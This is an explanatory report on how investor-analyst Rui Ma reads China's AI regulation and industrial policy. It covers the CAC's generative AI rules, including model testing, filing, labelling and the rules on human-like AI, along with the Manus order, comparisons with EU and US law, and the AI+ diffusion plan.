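# Rui Ma on Chinese AI regulation and industrial policy

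## Rui Ma and the Chinese state bodies she writes about

Rui Ma is an investor and analyst who explains Chinese technology to an English-speaking audience. In 2018 she founded Tech Buzz China, which became known as a podcast and now also publishes research and takes groups of investors to visit Chinese companies. Most of her recent writing is about artificial intelligence and robotics, and much of it covers the role of China's national and local governments in both.

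Those governments control AI through rules on what AI services may produce and how companies must register and test them. They also promote it through industrial policy, which is government action to build up chosen industries with plans, money, land, procurement or services. Ma has written far more about promotion than about control, which her career partly explains.

### Career and business

According to ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, Ma holds a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, and later degrees from universities in China, Europe and the United States. She spent about a decade in mergers and acquisitions and in private equity, at Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and the Raine Group. According to the investor database of the venture firm NFX, she joined Merrill Lynch in 2005 and worked on property investments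 in Greater China for Morgan Stanley in 2007 and 2008. From 2013 to 2016, it lists her as the partner for Greater China at 500 Startups, a Silicon Valley fund that invests in very young companies.

She started the podcast with Pandaily, a media outlet on Chinese technology. In a pandemic-era interview with Telum Media, *Telum Talks To... Rui Ma, Co-Host, Tech Buzz China*, she said she did not consider herself a typical journalist. She broke no news, and her many sources generally spoke off the record. Her work resembled an investor's research on a company, presented as an explainer. She never invited company representatives as guests because she worried about objectivity.

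The business around the podcast has several sources of income, including a paid newsletter. The firm, Tech Buzz China, announced the newsletter's relaunch in *Tech Buzz China is back!*, setting the price at $25 a month or $250 a year and promising articles based on interviews from Six Degrees Intelligence, an expert network (a company that charges clients to put them in touch with industry insiders). In the same notice, Ma said she was stepping back from daily work on the newsletter to focus on investing in startups, and would offer any co-investment opportunities to its paying community first. She had already run the TBC Syndicate, a group that invested in young companies with some link to Chinese technology.

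After 2023 she spent two years at a small AI startup in Silicon Valley, where she oversaw sales and some operations, she told Bernard Leong in the October 2026 podcast interview *Mapping the China AI Ecosystem with Rui Ma*. In 2023 at least half of her own firm's research still dealt with e-commerce and similar platforms. By the time of the interview, the firm covered almost exclusively AI and robotics, with some work on new energy and a little on semiconductors. She has also advised AI companies and founded an AI school, according to *Investment themes from China's internet era to AI era* in the newsletter AI Proem.

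### How she gathers evidence

Ma told Leong that she was spending two to four weeks of every quarter in China, partly to keep up and partly to guide investors and executives. In April 2026 she led two trips, for roughly 30 investors, founders and operators from more than ten countries, to companies in Shanghai, Liuzhou, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Afterwards her firm suspended open-enrolment trips for the rest of the year but continued to offer bespoke ones. She also co-leads the Youth Tech China Trek, a separate programme of company visits for young people.

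Working this way, she sees things that documents do not show. Ma (2026), in *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Ready*, described trying to meet one well-known robotics company in April. The investment and strategy staff who had agreed to the meeting were all away visiting local governments, so three departments passed her group along before the head of government affairs received them. The episode conveys how much of a Chinese robotics firm's time goes into courting cities and being courted by them. Because she had also visited robotics companies in September 2025 and January 2026, she could say that activity had jumped in April.

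These trips have blind spots, some of which are clear from her own account. Much of what her hosts said was confidential, so readers cannot check it. She wrote that companies build their elaborate exhibition halls partly as marketing and partly to make the public comfortable with new technology and proud of the industry behind it. Visitors therefore see what the company wants them to see. Another visitor to Chinese AI companies in 2026 warned in *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, written for the newsletter Lingua Sinica, that the sources at each lab were doing their best to make a favourable impression. The trips are also skewed towards successes, because failed firms do not receive delegations and there is little reason to visit a city whose industrial policy came to nothing.

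Ma has given a version of this warning herself. In *Inside China's Real Advantage*, her account of a trip she arranged for energy executives at a private investor's request, she remarked that Shanghai felt more muted than she remembered, but declined to draw a conclusion. "Street-level observation is a poor substitute for data," she wrote, adding that anecdote depends heavily on where one goes and with whom. A younger friend had told her that the city's energy was fine and that she had not been where young people were. Ma applied this caution to malls and street life, but treated what she saw in factories as stronger evidence. That is reasonable up to a point, since a production line is harder to stage than a mood. But the group visited six factories on an itinerary designed to show how China manufactures at scale, so what she saw there also depended on where she went.

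Ma's business interests may bias her judgement. She benefits when readers find China important, because people who think so buy research and trips. She also depends on companies agreeing to visits, which may discourage her from criticising any one of them harshly. She has less reason to flatter a whole technology, and her published verdicts are often unflattering. She came back from the April trips less convinced that humanoid robots would soon be useful in homes, and reported plenty of waste and hype. After the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai that July, *WAIC 2026* (Tech Buzz China and Ma, 2026) described the robot demonstrations as narrow, slow and highly structured. It supported this with a survey of 119 industry participants, 57% of whom found most of the demonstrations fairly ordinary. The survey came from a partner of Tech Buzz China, the Shenzhen Robotics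 Association, which had little to gain from that result.

A more serious limit for the study of AI policy is that the officials in her trip reports work for cities that want factories, and none are from the national internet regulator. Her April report opens with a single line on China's new guidelines for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), then turns to robots, capital and local government. She therefore offers first-hand evidence on how cities recruit companies, but much less on individual AI rules.

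### Her outlook on AI

In the October 2026 interview, Ma called herself a techno-optimist. She said a quiz she had just taken from an American group classed her as a "defensive accelerationist". Accelerationists want technology to develop faster. The defensive version comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In 2023 he argued for speeding up technologies that protect people, such as better cybersecurity and defences against pandemics, ahead of those that favour an attacker.

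Ma's explanation was looser. She said it apparently meant that she favoured acceleration, though not because she believed AI would take over and destroy the world. She expected AI to be far more useful as a tool for defending against bad actors and solving problems. The part about defence fits Buterin's idea, but Buterin takes the danger of runaway AI seriously, and Ma's version leaves it out. She reported the quiz result with an "apparently", so it is weak evidence of her views, but the optimism is consistent with the rest of her work.

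Her fullest comment on how Chinese experts talk about advanced AI concerns the report *Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049*, which a group of institutes presented on 6 December 2025 at the Tengchong Scientists Forum in Yunnan province. It sets out ten visions, from household robots to commercial fusion power. In the first, early prototypes of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person across most tasks) arrive by 2030. By 2035 AI can partly improve itself, and the division of labour begins to change substantially. By 2049 it has become artificial superintelligence, surpassing the human brain.

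In *What Chinese Scientists Think the World Could Look Like By 2049*, Ma was struck by how little hesitation she found in the report. The contributors named superintelligence, advanced gene editing and brain-computer interfaces directly, spent little time on whether anyone should pursue them, and called for no pause. They raised concerns about privacy, dignity and widening gaps between people, but did not emphasise worst cases. Ma inferred that the contributors assumed the technologies would advance anyway and that the debate worth having was over how to shape them. She did not say that she shared this assumption, and she recommended approaching the report with interest, scepticism and restraint.

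She also told readers not to take it as an official position. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) was less careful and reported that "China" had unveiled the country's first comprehensive effort of this kind. The state was certainly involved, since the provincial government of Yunnan co-hosted the forum with the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST, *Tengchong Scientists Forum 2025 Opens in Yunnan*, 2025). But the contributors came from the forum's own centre, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the research arms of Huawei, Tencent, China Mobile and a state power company. Most of these organisations build or sell the technologies in question, so they were unlikely to propose a halt.

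Not everyone at Tengchong shared the report's calm view. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, warned the same forum that people could misuse large language models to help synthesise harmful DNA sequences, according to Science and Technology Daily (2025). Xi Jinping has also told the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Ma's reading of the document holds up well, but the document is a poor guide to Chinese opinion at large.

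She has found the Chinese public anxious about AI but not very angry about it. After the April trips she wrote that people worried about jobs and about what their children should study, but seldom called AI theft or an existential evil, as Americans often do. She expected robotaxis to be more politically sensitive than factory robots, because few young people want repetitive factory work, while driving is a fallback job for very many people. That argument is plausible on its face, but her impression of the public mood comes from company visits with foreign investors, so her own warning about anecdotes applies to it.

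### Who makes Chinese AI policy

The Communist Party's leadership sets the overall direction, and the State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into national plans. In 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, aiming to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. In August 2025 it issued the AI+ plan, to spread AI through the economy, public services and government.

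Beneath it, several ministries and agencies compete for influence, and the balance among them has shifted more than once. Singer and Sheehan (2025) trace these shifts in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment study. The Ministry of Science and Technology led from 2017, setting up advisory committees and directing money to research and applications. From 2020, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took the lead. It began by managing online content and expanded into data, cybersecurity and algorithms once recommendation systems were determining what hundreds of millions of people read and watched. It remains the main regulator of AI services offered to the public.

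After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while the Chinese economy was weak, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, gained influence. It began pressing for checks on how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence. It also signed the Interim Measures, the 2023 rules for generative AI, second after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan explain that Chinese officials read the order of signatures as a ranking, which affects budgets and careers. The other five included the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees manufacturing and telecommunications and so plays a large part in bringing AI into factories.

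Singer and Sheehan see a cycle behind these changes. China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it to promote growth when they feel behind. In the past, economic and technological conditions pushed policy in the same direction. Since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, they have pushed in different directions, because China's AI companies are strong but its economy is weak. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan were not yet willing to name a leading agency for the new period. Four phases in eight years are too few to infer a law from, but they show that the Chinese government has no single, fixed view of AI.

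Provinces, cities and counties carry out much of the promotion. A province contains large cities, which oversee counties and smaller "county-level" cities such as Liyang, a battery-making centre of about 800,000 people that Ma has described in detail. Each level adapts the national aim to its own resources. Liaoning, a province of old heavy industry, responded to the call for AI+ by setting a target of 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) for its AI industry by 2027. Shenzhen plans to put AI into advanced manufacturing in 2026 and 2027, with 100 "scenarios", or settings for use, according to ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news. The lower levels then handle land and permits and recruit companies.

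Local governments, which Ma knows best as builders of industry, can also control access to companies. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to leave its staff alone.

### Rules and plans

A binding rule places a duty on someone, usually a company, and an authority can punish a breach. For example, the CAC's labelling measures have required providers since September 2025 to mark AI-generated content with both a visible notice and a tag in the file's metadata.

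A plan sets aims and targets, mainly for officials. A company can ignore the 2017 plan without breaking the law. Ministries, banks, state-owned firms and local governments use the plan to learn what the leadership wants, and they direct money and attention accordingly. In 2017 the state already had a large network of public venture funds, to which governments had been adding an average of 238 a year, and the plan directed that network toward AI. Officials also had their own reasons to take part, since a visible AI project attracts investment and makes an administration look competent.

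Singer and Sheehan called AI+ a "policy meme", a rallying cry that didn't divide tasks among ministries. They wrote a month before the State Council published its plan, so the term fits the slogan better than the plan. The leadership has since given AI+ more weight. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 includes a call for its full implementation, according to *China's AI reality goes beyond market volatility* (2026) by the state news agency Xinhua.

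In practice, the line between the two is blurred. The CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to "actively transmit positive energy", but Singer and Sheehan judge this duty too vague to enforce, which makes it closer to exhortation than to law. Policy targets can also become binding requirements. Ma reported from her factory trip that authorities refuse business licences to firms that cannot meet green goals, and that new AI data centres must run on 80% renewable energy.

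## Rules for generative AI: registration, testing and content control

China has no single law on AI. The CAC has issued separate rules, often jointly with other ministries, as each new kind of service became popular. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls this approach targeted and problem-driven. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, rules on "deep synthesis" (using software to generate or alter text, voices, images and video) in January 2023, and the Interim Measures in August 2023. Labelling rules followed in September 2025, and rules on AI that imitates human personality in July 2026.

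There are no known comments by Ma on the Interim Measures, model filing, labelling or the Manus order, so this account of them relies on officials, lawyers and scholars. Her recorded views on regulation date mostly from 2021 to 2023 and concern technology companies in general.

### Launching a chatbot

An invented company, Lantern, has trained its own language model and wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot. The Interim Measures apply because they cover the use of generative AI to provide services to "the public" within China, as Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures* explains. Article 2 of the Measures would exempt Lantern if it kept the model for its own staff or for research.

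Most of the work before launch comes from Article 17, which requires a security assessment and algorithm registration for any service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation" (roughly, one that people could use to spread views or to organise). The wording is vague, and it would be hard to argue that a general chatbot open to everyone falls outside it.

For the security assessment, Lantern tests its model against a technical document called TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, ranging from incitement against the state to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, and sets numerical pass marks:

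| What Lantern tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Under these marks, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. The last mark rules out the easiest way to comply, a chatbot that declines anything near politics. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so Lantern has to teach the model to give approved answers as well as to refuse.

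The 2022 rules require Lantern to register its algorithm by telling the CAC what it does and submitting a self-assessment within ten working days after the service starts. The 2023 deep synthesis rules extended this duty to companies that supply the technology to others (Xie, Ren and Zhou 2026, *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations*). If Lantern also recommends content or products, the 2022 rules require it to let users switch off personalisation and forbid it to charge customers unfairly different prices based on their habits.

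Filing the model is a separate step, and it matters most for the launch date. Lantern sends its test results and a description of its training data to the provincial office of the CAC, which can try out the model itself before passing the file to Beijing. The Chinese term means "filing", but in practice the procedure works much like a licence, because companies wait for it to finish before they open a chatbot to the public. If Lantern had built its product on another company's filed model, it could have followed a lighter procedure, registering the application with the provincial office alone.

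By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 applications built on other companies' models had completed the local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals at 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Registered applications are therefore growing faster than filed services. Many companies evidently succeed, although the announcement does not include the number that failed or gave up. Once Lantern completes the process, it must show users the name of its model and the filing number.

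Article 4 of the Interim Measures sets out what the chatbot may not produce. Its output must uphold "socialist core values", and the banned content includes calls to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, material that harms the country's image, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography. The Japan Times (2023) compared these demands to the censorship that websites and apps already faced. But deleting an output, as a website would delete a post, is not enough for a language model, because it composes a new answer each time. If Lantern finds illegal output, it must stop it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the matter.

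Finally, Lantern adds the two labels that the CAC requires. The visible label can be a line of text in or beside the chatbot's answers, a spoken notice in audio, or a mark on an image. The second label, in the file's metadata, states that the content is synthetic and gives its maker and a reference number. Platforms where users post the file have to check for that metadata and add their own notice. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, Lantern can provide one, but it must first make the user responsible for labelling it and then keep a record for at least six months.

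### How the final text softened the draft

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on 11 April 2023 (English translation in Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data were accurate and that generated content was true. No company could have honestly promised this, since language models produce false statements. The final text instead calls for effective measures to improve accuracy. It also omits the draft's three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content.

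PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes that the final version also removed the fines set out in the draft and the threat to terminate services. Where no other law applies, officials first ask a company to fix the violation, and suspend the service if it refuses or the breach is serious. Lantern could still face fines under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

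In *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, Jia and Wang (2023) called the regulation much more supportive than expected and noted that it appeared a day after Premier Li Qiang encouraged the big technology companies. Singer and Sheehan, in their study for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), describe a cycle in which Beijing loosens control when it feels behind, and the softening fits that cycle.

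The legal scholar Angela Zhang (2024) goes further in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the Interim Measures and local AI laws offer the Chinese public little protection and chiefly help the industry, by signalling what the state wants and coordinating those who act on it. Her argument is persuasive on penalties and accuracy, but less so on political content, where the final text kept the draft's requirements and the filing procedure lets officials enforce them before launch. The paper also predates the rules on human-like AI, under which companies have already lost some products.

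### AI that imitates people

If Lantern now adds a character that remembers the user's day, asks about it and behaves like a girlfriend, it comes under the rules that the CAC and four other bodies issued on 10 April 2026. These rules apply to services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer sustained emotional interaction.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the December 2025 draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance beyond content control. It warned that much would depend on whether the rules covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. According to Xinhua (2026), the final text exempts customer service, work assistance, education and research unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. A general chatbot with a warm manner remains a borderline case.

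Lantern may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. For adults, it must not flatter users excessively, encourage dependence that damages their real relationships, or manipulate them emotionally into unreasonable decisions. HKCNA's *China Implements Measures on Human-like AI Interaction* (2026) reports that Lantern must tell users they are talking to an AI and show a pop-up or similar notice to those who seem to be becoming dependent. It also needs ways to recognise distress and intervene in a crisis. *In Force from Today: Human-like, Not a Replacement for Humans* (Zhang and Cai, 2026) reports that it must submit a security assessment to the provincial CAC office if it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

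Legal Daily's *The Extension of Norms in AI Governance* (2026), a commentary by Chen Zihan, calls this the third stage of Chinese AI law, after rules on data and networks, and then rules on content. It argues that each message in a conversation can be lawful while the messages together amount to emotional manipulation. A filter that checks one answer at a time will miss that, so regulators have to look at how the product is designed and what its maker wants from the user.

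The effects were quick. Alibaba and ByteDance disabled persona features in their chatbots, according to Caixin's *China's First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026). Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October, the CAC identified only one as offering human-like interaction. Two months is too short a time to show whether the rules have reduced harm or only the number of companions available.

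### Ma on the campaign against technology firms

Ma's main statements on regulation concern an earlier crackdown on technology companies. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant, the finance company linked to Alibaba, days before it was due. Over the following year they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for breaking competition law and removed the ride-hailing app Didi from app stores soon after it listed in New York, according to Axios' *China's homegrown techlash* (2021). New limits on tutoring and children's gaming followed.

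In October 2021 Ma discussed the campaign on Asia Matters' podcast *China Tackles its Tech Titans*. She thought the Ant listing probably should have been stopped, but called the regulators' delay a great failure. She said media rules were primarily about control, while financial rules like those for Ant had economic aims. She had once worked in media and described it as very tightly controlled.

Ma made her most specific comment on regulating algorithms in the same conversation. A policy document from nine agencies had suggested that companies might need approval before using an algorithm. Ma wondered whether a company would have to reapply after every change, and whether this would protect people or "slow down innovation and create a lot of nonsensical paperwork". The 2022 rules required registration after launch instead, which largely met her objection. A year later, the model filing requirement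 brought back something close to prior approval for chatbots, and her question applies there too.

By May 2022 the economy was weak and senior officials were speaking favourably of technology companies again. ChinaFile asked several specialists whether Beijing was changing course. Ma answered that the government was signalling that most of the "rectification" was complete and that supportive policies might follow, but that it did not mean to undo its new rules. She saw most of the rules on competition, privacy and cybersecurity as long-planned updates that brought a very loose system up to the standard of developed economies. She wrote that officials believe an industry needs regulation to succeed, and that they seldom measure "healthy development" by profits.

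That forecast held up. In January 2023, RANE's *As Big Tech Investigations Ease, China Ramps Up Private Sector Oversight* (2023) reported that investigations were easing while supervision grew. Others had made similar forecasts. Ruihan Huang, in the ChinaFile discussion, also thought the crackdown was over and the regulations permanent. Linghao Bao of the consultancy Trivium China, quoted in The China Project's *Beijing softens its tone on tech* (2022), predicted a pause of perhaps six months in a long-term crackdown.

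Ma's account of the motive is more open to dispute. Graham Webster of Stanford University, who appeared with her in both discussions, agreed that the privacy law closely followed the European model, but said it barely addressed state surveillance. He also thought regulators had punished Ant and Didi partly for appearing to defy them. Xibai Xu, another ChinaFile contributor, thought the Party wanted comprehensive control over where and how private business develops. The catching-up explanation fits the texts of the laws well but is much weaker on the timing of the punishments.

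### Why Chinese labs did not build ChatGPT

Ma discussed these companies again on 30 April 2023, in Analyse Asia's *The Evolution of Tech Giants in China 2023 with Rui Ma*. She had asked a couple of people affiliated with top Chinese AI labs why they had not created ChatGPT. They all told her that OpenAI probably had no idea what was going to happen either. She explained that generative AI had required a lot of investment without anyone knowing the outcome.

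A rival explanation is that state censorship made an unpredictable chatbot too dangerous to release, and that entrepreneurs learned from the government's campaign to avoid bold projects. Both claims are plausible, and Ma's sources were poorly placed to confirm them, since people at Chinese labs have good reason not to blame their government, even in private.

But other evidence supports what they told her. Lingua Sinica recounts that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he decided to hire language-model researchers only after ChatGPT had become popular. Grace Shao, who writes the newsletter AI Proem, said in Analyse Asia's *The Truth About China's Generative AI Revolution Nobody Talks About* that Chinese investors wanted proof of a concept before they funded it. Google also moved after OpenAI, even though it had invented the underlying technology and did not face Chinese censorship.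 The campaign mostly hit consumer internet businesses, and Xu noted that the state counted AI among the industries it favoured.

The two explanations can both be true, since companies tend to cut expensive projects with unknown results when they cannot tell what regulators will do next. The labs' answer explains why nobody in China set out to build ChatGPT in particular, but not why Chinese companies made fewer open-ended bets of that size. The campaign may have contributed to this by making investors more cautious. Censorship may have made Chinese products worse, but it looks like the weaker explanation for the delay, because content rules restrict public services far more than research and Chinese companies caught up quickly after the rules had become stricter.

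Ma tends to give state controls less weight than others do. In The China Project's May 2022 *Q&A*, she called the effects of the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, "grossly exaggerated" in the history of the Chinese internet. She thought Google was the only foreign company that would probably have beaten its Chinese rival.

### The Manus order

The state can also control who owns an AI company. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore in June 2025. Meta bought it that December for around $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 28)* (2026), and in January China's commerce ministry announced a review. On 27 April 2026 the NDRC, the planning ministry, issued a one-sentence notice ordering the parties to undo the deal.

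China blocked Meta's acquisition of the AI firm Manus under its rules for reviewing the security of foreign investment. According to the law firm O'Melveny, this was the first time China had used those rules to unwind a completed deal. Beijing also reportedly stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country. Dylan Loh, a scholar at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, read the decision as a signal that China will guard talent, technology and data in strategic fields (NTU, *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus*, 2026).

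Ren (2026), in *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora's Box Manus Opened*, compared the shock of the Manus order to that of the halted Ant listing. Both decisions came very late and upset investors well beyond the company concerned. But the Ant case opened a campaign against a whole sector at home, while the Manus order stopped a foreign buyer. The Manus order also surprised specialists less. Trivium China had predicted in January that Beijing would intervene, as it recalled in *Beijing pulls a new lever* (2026).

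### Comparison with the European Union and the United States

Yu (2026) notes in *China's Approach to AI* that many observers call the Chinese approach "vertical", with separate rules for each use of AI, and the European one "horizontal". The EU's AI Act is a single law that sorts AI systems by risk and adds duties for general-purpose models. The United States relies mainly on state laws. Just Security, comparing American law with China's rules on AI companions, describes a fragmented set of state laws centred on child protection and suicide prevention, and calls for federal regulation of emotional dependence.

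For a company like Lantern, the main differences are these:

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law regulates | Political and other content, training data, labels, emotional dependence | Risks to safety and rights; documentation and copyright for general-purpose models | Particular harms, mostly under state law; in California also catastrophic risks from the largest models |
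| When a provider must act | Tests and files before a public launch, then labels and monitors | Prepares documents before release; needs no official approval for an ordinary chatbot | In California, publishes safety information by the release of a large new model; protects users of companion chatbots during operation |
| Who enforces | The CAC and its provincial offices, with other ministries | The European Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most other systems | State attorneys general; the Federal Trade Commission for deceptive practices; users through lawsuits under some state laws |

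China therefore relies more than Europe on checks before launch and less on penalties afterwards. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models, whereas the Interim Measures contain no fines of their own. California's law on the largest models, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to publish how they manage dangers such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and to report serious incidents. The Interim Measures mainly cover what chatbots tell the public, so Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* is only partly right to argue that China already has the rules Americans want.

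In the May 2022 interview with The China Project, Ma compared China's technology rules with those of developed countries, though she has not compared these AI laws. She divided the rules into three groups. The first were peculiar to China, such as those that destroyed the tutoring business, and she said investors could only stay alert and keep away. The second caught up with developed countries, and Beijing had announced them well in advance. The third dealt with new technologies in which China hoped to lead, such as the rules on algorithms. Even these were somewhat predictable, she said, because China was largely putting into practice what developed countries had discussed but not yet adopted.

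The later AI rules partly support Ma's view. China's labelling duties and its protections for users of AI companions resemble ideas from Europe and California, and the Interim Measures took effect a year before the AI Act entered into force. But the political content rules extend to generative AI the media controls she described in 2021. They do not fit her third group, because neither Brussels nor Washington was discussing anything like them.

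## The AI+ plan and the aim of cheap, widely used AI

The State Council published the AI+ plan on 26 August 2025. Officials add an industry to the name, as in "AI+manufacturing", a formula copied from the "Internet+" campaign of 2015. CSET's English translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), lists six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation.

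### Targets and means

The plan calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The "intelligent economy" should also be a major source of growth by 2030, and China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society by 2035.

The sentence that sets the 70% target does not define it. It could mean the share of people, companies or devices, and the difference matters because most people might own a phone with AI features long before most factories use an agent. The Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese specialists in law or policy, whether the figures covered the six fields or the whole economy. They gave different answers, and most said the text was unclear. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, he concluded that the targets were close to impossible to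 hit, had no workable measure, and served mainly as a gesture.

To achieve its aims, the plan calls for more data, computing power and trained people, and a strong supply of open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Most of this repeats earlier policy, according to Sheehan, but some proposals are more specific. The plan proposes that universities count open-source work towards students' credits and that the state open up copyrighted material paid for with public money. One sentence calls for assessing the risk that AI applications pose to jobs. Sheehan had not seen such a high-ranking document address that risk directly before.

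Like the 2017 plan, AI+ is a signal and assigns no budget. Sheehan calls this method "call and response". After the earlier plan, for example, a Nanjing development zone put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund, and a branch of the Beijing police bought software for tracking people on camera. He thinks many such projects were wasteful but that the campaigns as a whole sped up the industry's development.

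### Signs of progress in 2026

The best official figures measure how much AI China uses in tokens, the small units of text that language models process. The National Data Bureau put average daily use at 100 billion tokens in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). These totals can't be converted into a penetration rate. An agent that carries out a task uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers a question, so the total can rise steeply without any new users.

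Other figures come closer to measuring reach. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, more than a quarter of China's population, according to Zhang Yaqi's *Do China's "Six Little AI Dragons" Earn Only 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's Revenue?* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported from WAIC, the AI conference in Shanghai, that demand among businesses had at least doubled by July, but that companies were struggling to connect AI to their old databases and working routines. Consumers already use AI widely, but the deeper change that the plan seeks in industry has barely begun.

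### Ma's account of what Beijing wants

In her October 2026 interview with Leong, Ma said the Chinese government was not looking to build a "multi-trillion dollar AI behemoth". Speaking as if she were the government, she said it would prefer the best technology to survive and not go bankrupt too early. It would also want that technology to spread at scale on a self-sufficient set of Chinese technologies, safe from foreign interference, and to keep getting cheaper. She also said China was trying to reach intelligence that is "too cheap to meter". She did not mention AI+ by name in these remarks, so linking them to the plan is an inference.

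The AI+ plan fits the aim of cheap, widely used AI. Sheehan noted that the plan does not present artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the driver of change and gives little space to the most advanced models. Some analysts suspect that the state's public focus on applications hides a serious effort to build AGI. Sheehan could not rule that out, but pointed out that the plan would direct scarce money, chips and talent to applications, which is a lot to give up for a disguise. Tech Buzz China and Ma had made a similar argument in July, describing the frontier model as an input to China's industrial system, not its end product.

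Ma's claim about the behemoth is her interpretation of the government's interests, not a report of what an official told her. Beijing does favour some companies, which it can do while still wanting cheap AI everywhere. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned, with a valuation that rests on its standing as a national champion and on expected state support.

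### Why Chinese AI is cheap

Ma gave Leong two reasons why China would aim for cheap AI. Chinese customers are very sensitive to price because incomes are much lower than in many developed countries. Manufacturing also makes up a far larger share of China's economy and workforce. She did not explain why that matters, but a factory with thin margins will add AI to a process only if the AI saves more than it costs.

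Competition is the third reason. After ChatGPT appeared, at least 130 Chinese language models were available by mid-2023, and a price war then cut what developers paid to use them by more than 90%, according to Wang in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Open models increase competition because any company with enough computers can sell access to them. Zhang Yaqi gives the example of Zhipu, a developer that released a model openly in August 2026 and offered it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A day later, twelve competitors were selling the same model. By mid-September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Zhipu, and Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on the site had fallen from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Total use of the model rose by 17% over the same period. The technology spread while its maker lost most of the business, which is close to the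 outcome Ma says Beijing would accept.

Chinese AI developers raised their prices during 2026, but their services remained much cheaper than American ones, according to *China's Seven Leading AI Vendors Reach $10.7 Billion in Annual Recurring Revenue* (Ifeng, 2026).

Leong introduced the interview by saying that cheap Chinese AI comes from "brutal domestic competition rather than an export plan", but Ma's July article gives exports a larger role. In it, Tech Buzz China and Ma wrote that open models and aggressive pricing make Chinese AI easier to distribute internationally, and that state financing, technical standards and partnerships help to expand markets abroad. Graylin and colleagues found that foreign demand had since become the main source of growth for Chinese labs. But they also cite press reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its most capable models, which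 would be odd if the government's main aim were to sell them. Domestic competition explains the low prices better than an export plan does, though the state has begun to take advantage of those prices.

### The electricity comparison

Ma's best-known example of China's advantages in AI is electricity. After touring Chinese AI companies in late July 2025, she wrote on X that people everywhere treated the supply of energy "as a given" and considered it a "solved problem". *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) brought the remark to a wide audience in *Fortune*. Ma told the magazine that she was not an energy expert and was relying on her meetings with insiders. She was at first reporting other people's attitude, but by late 2025 she herself wrote that China had effectively solved the problem of power for AI "at least for the near term".

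Specialists support the general point. David Fishman, who studies China's electricity sector, told Roytburg that the country's reserve margin (its spare generating capacity) had never dropped below 80 to 100%, while American regional grids typically keep about 15%. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States.

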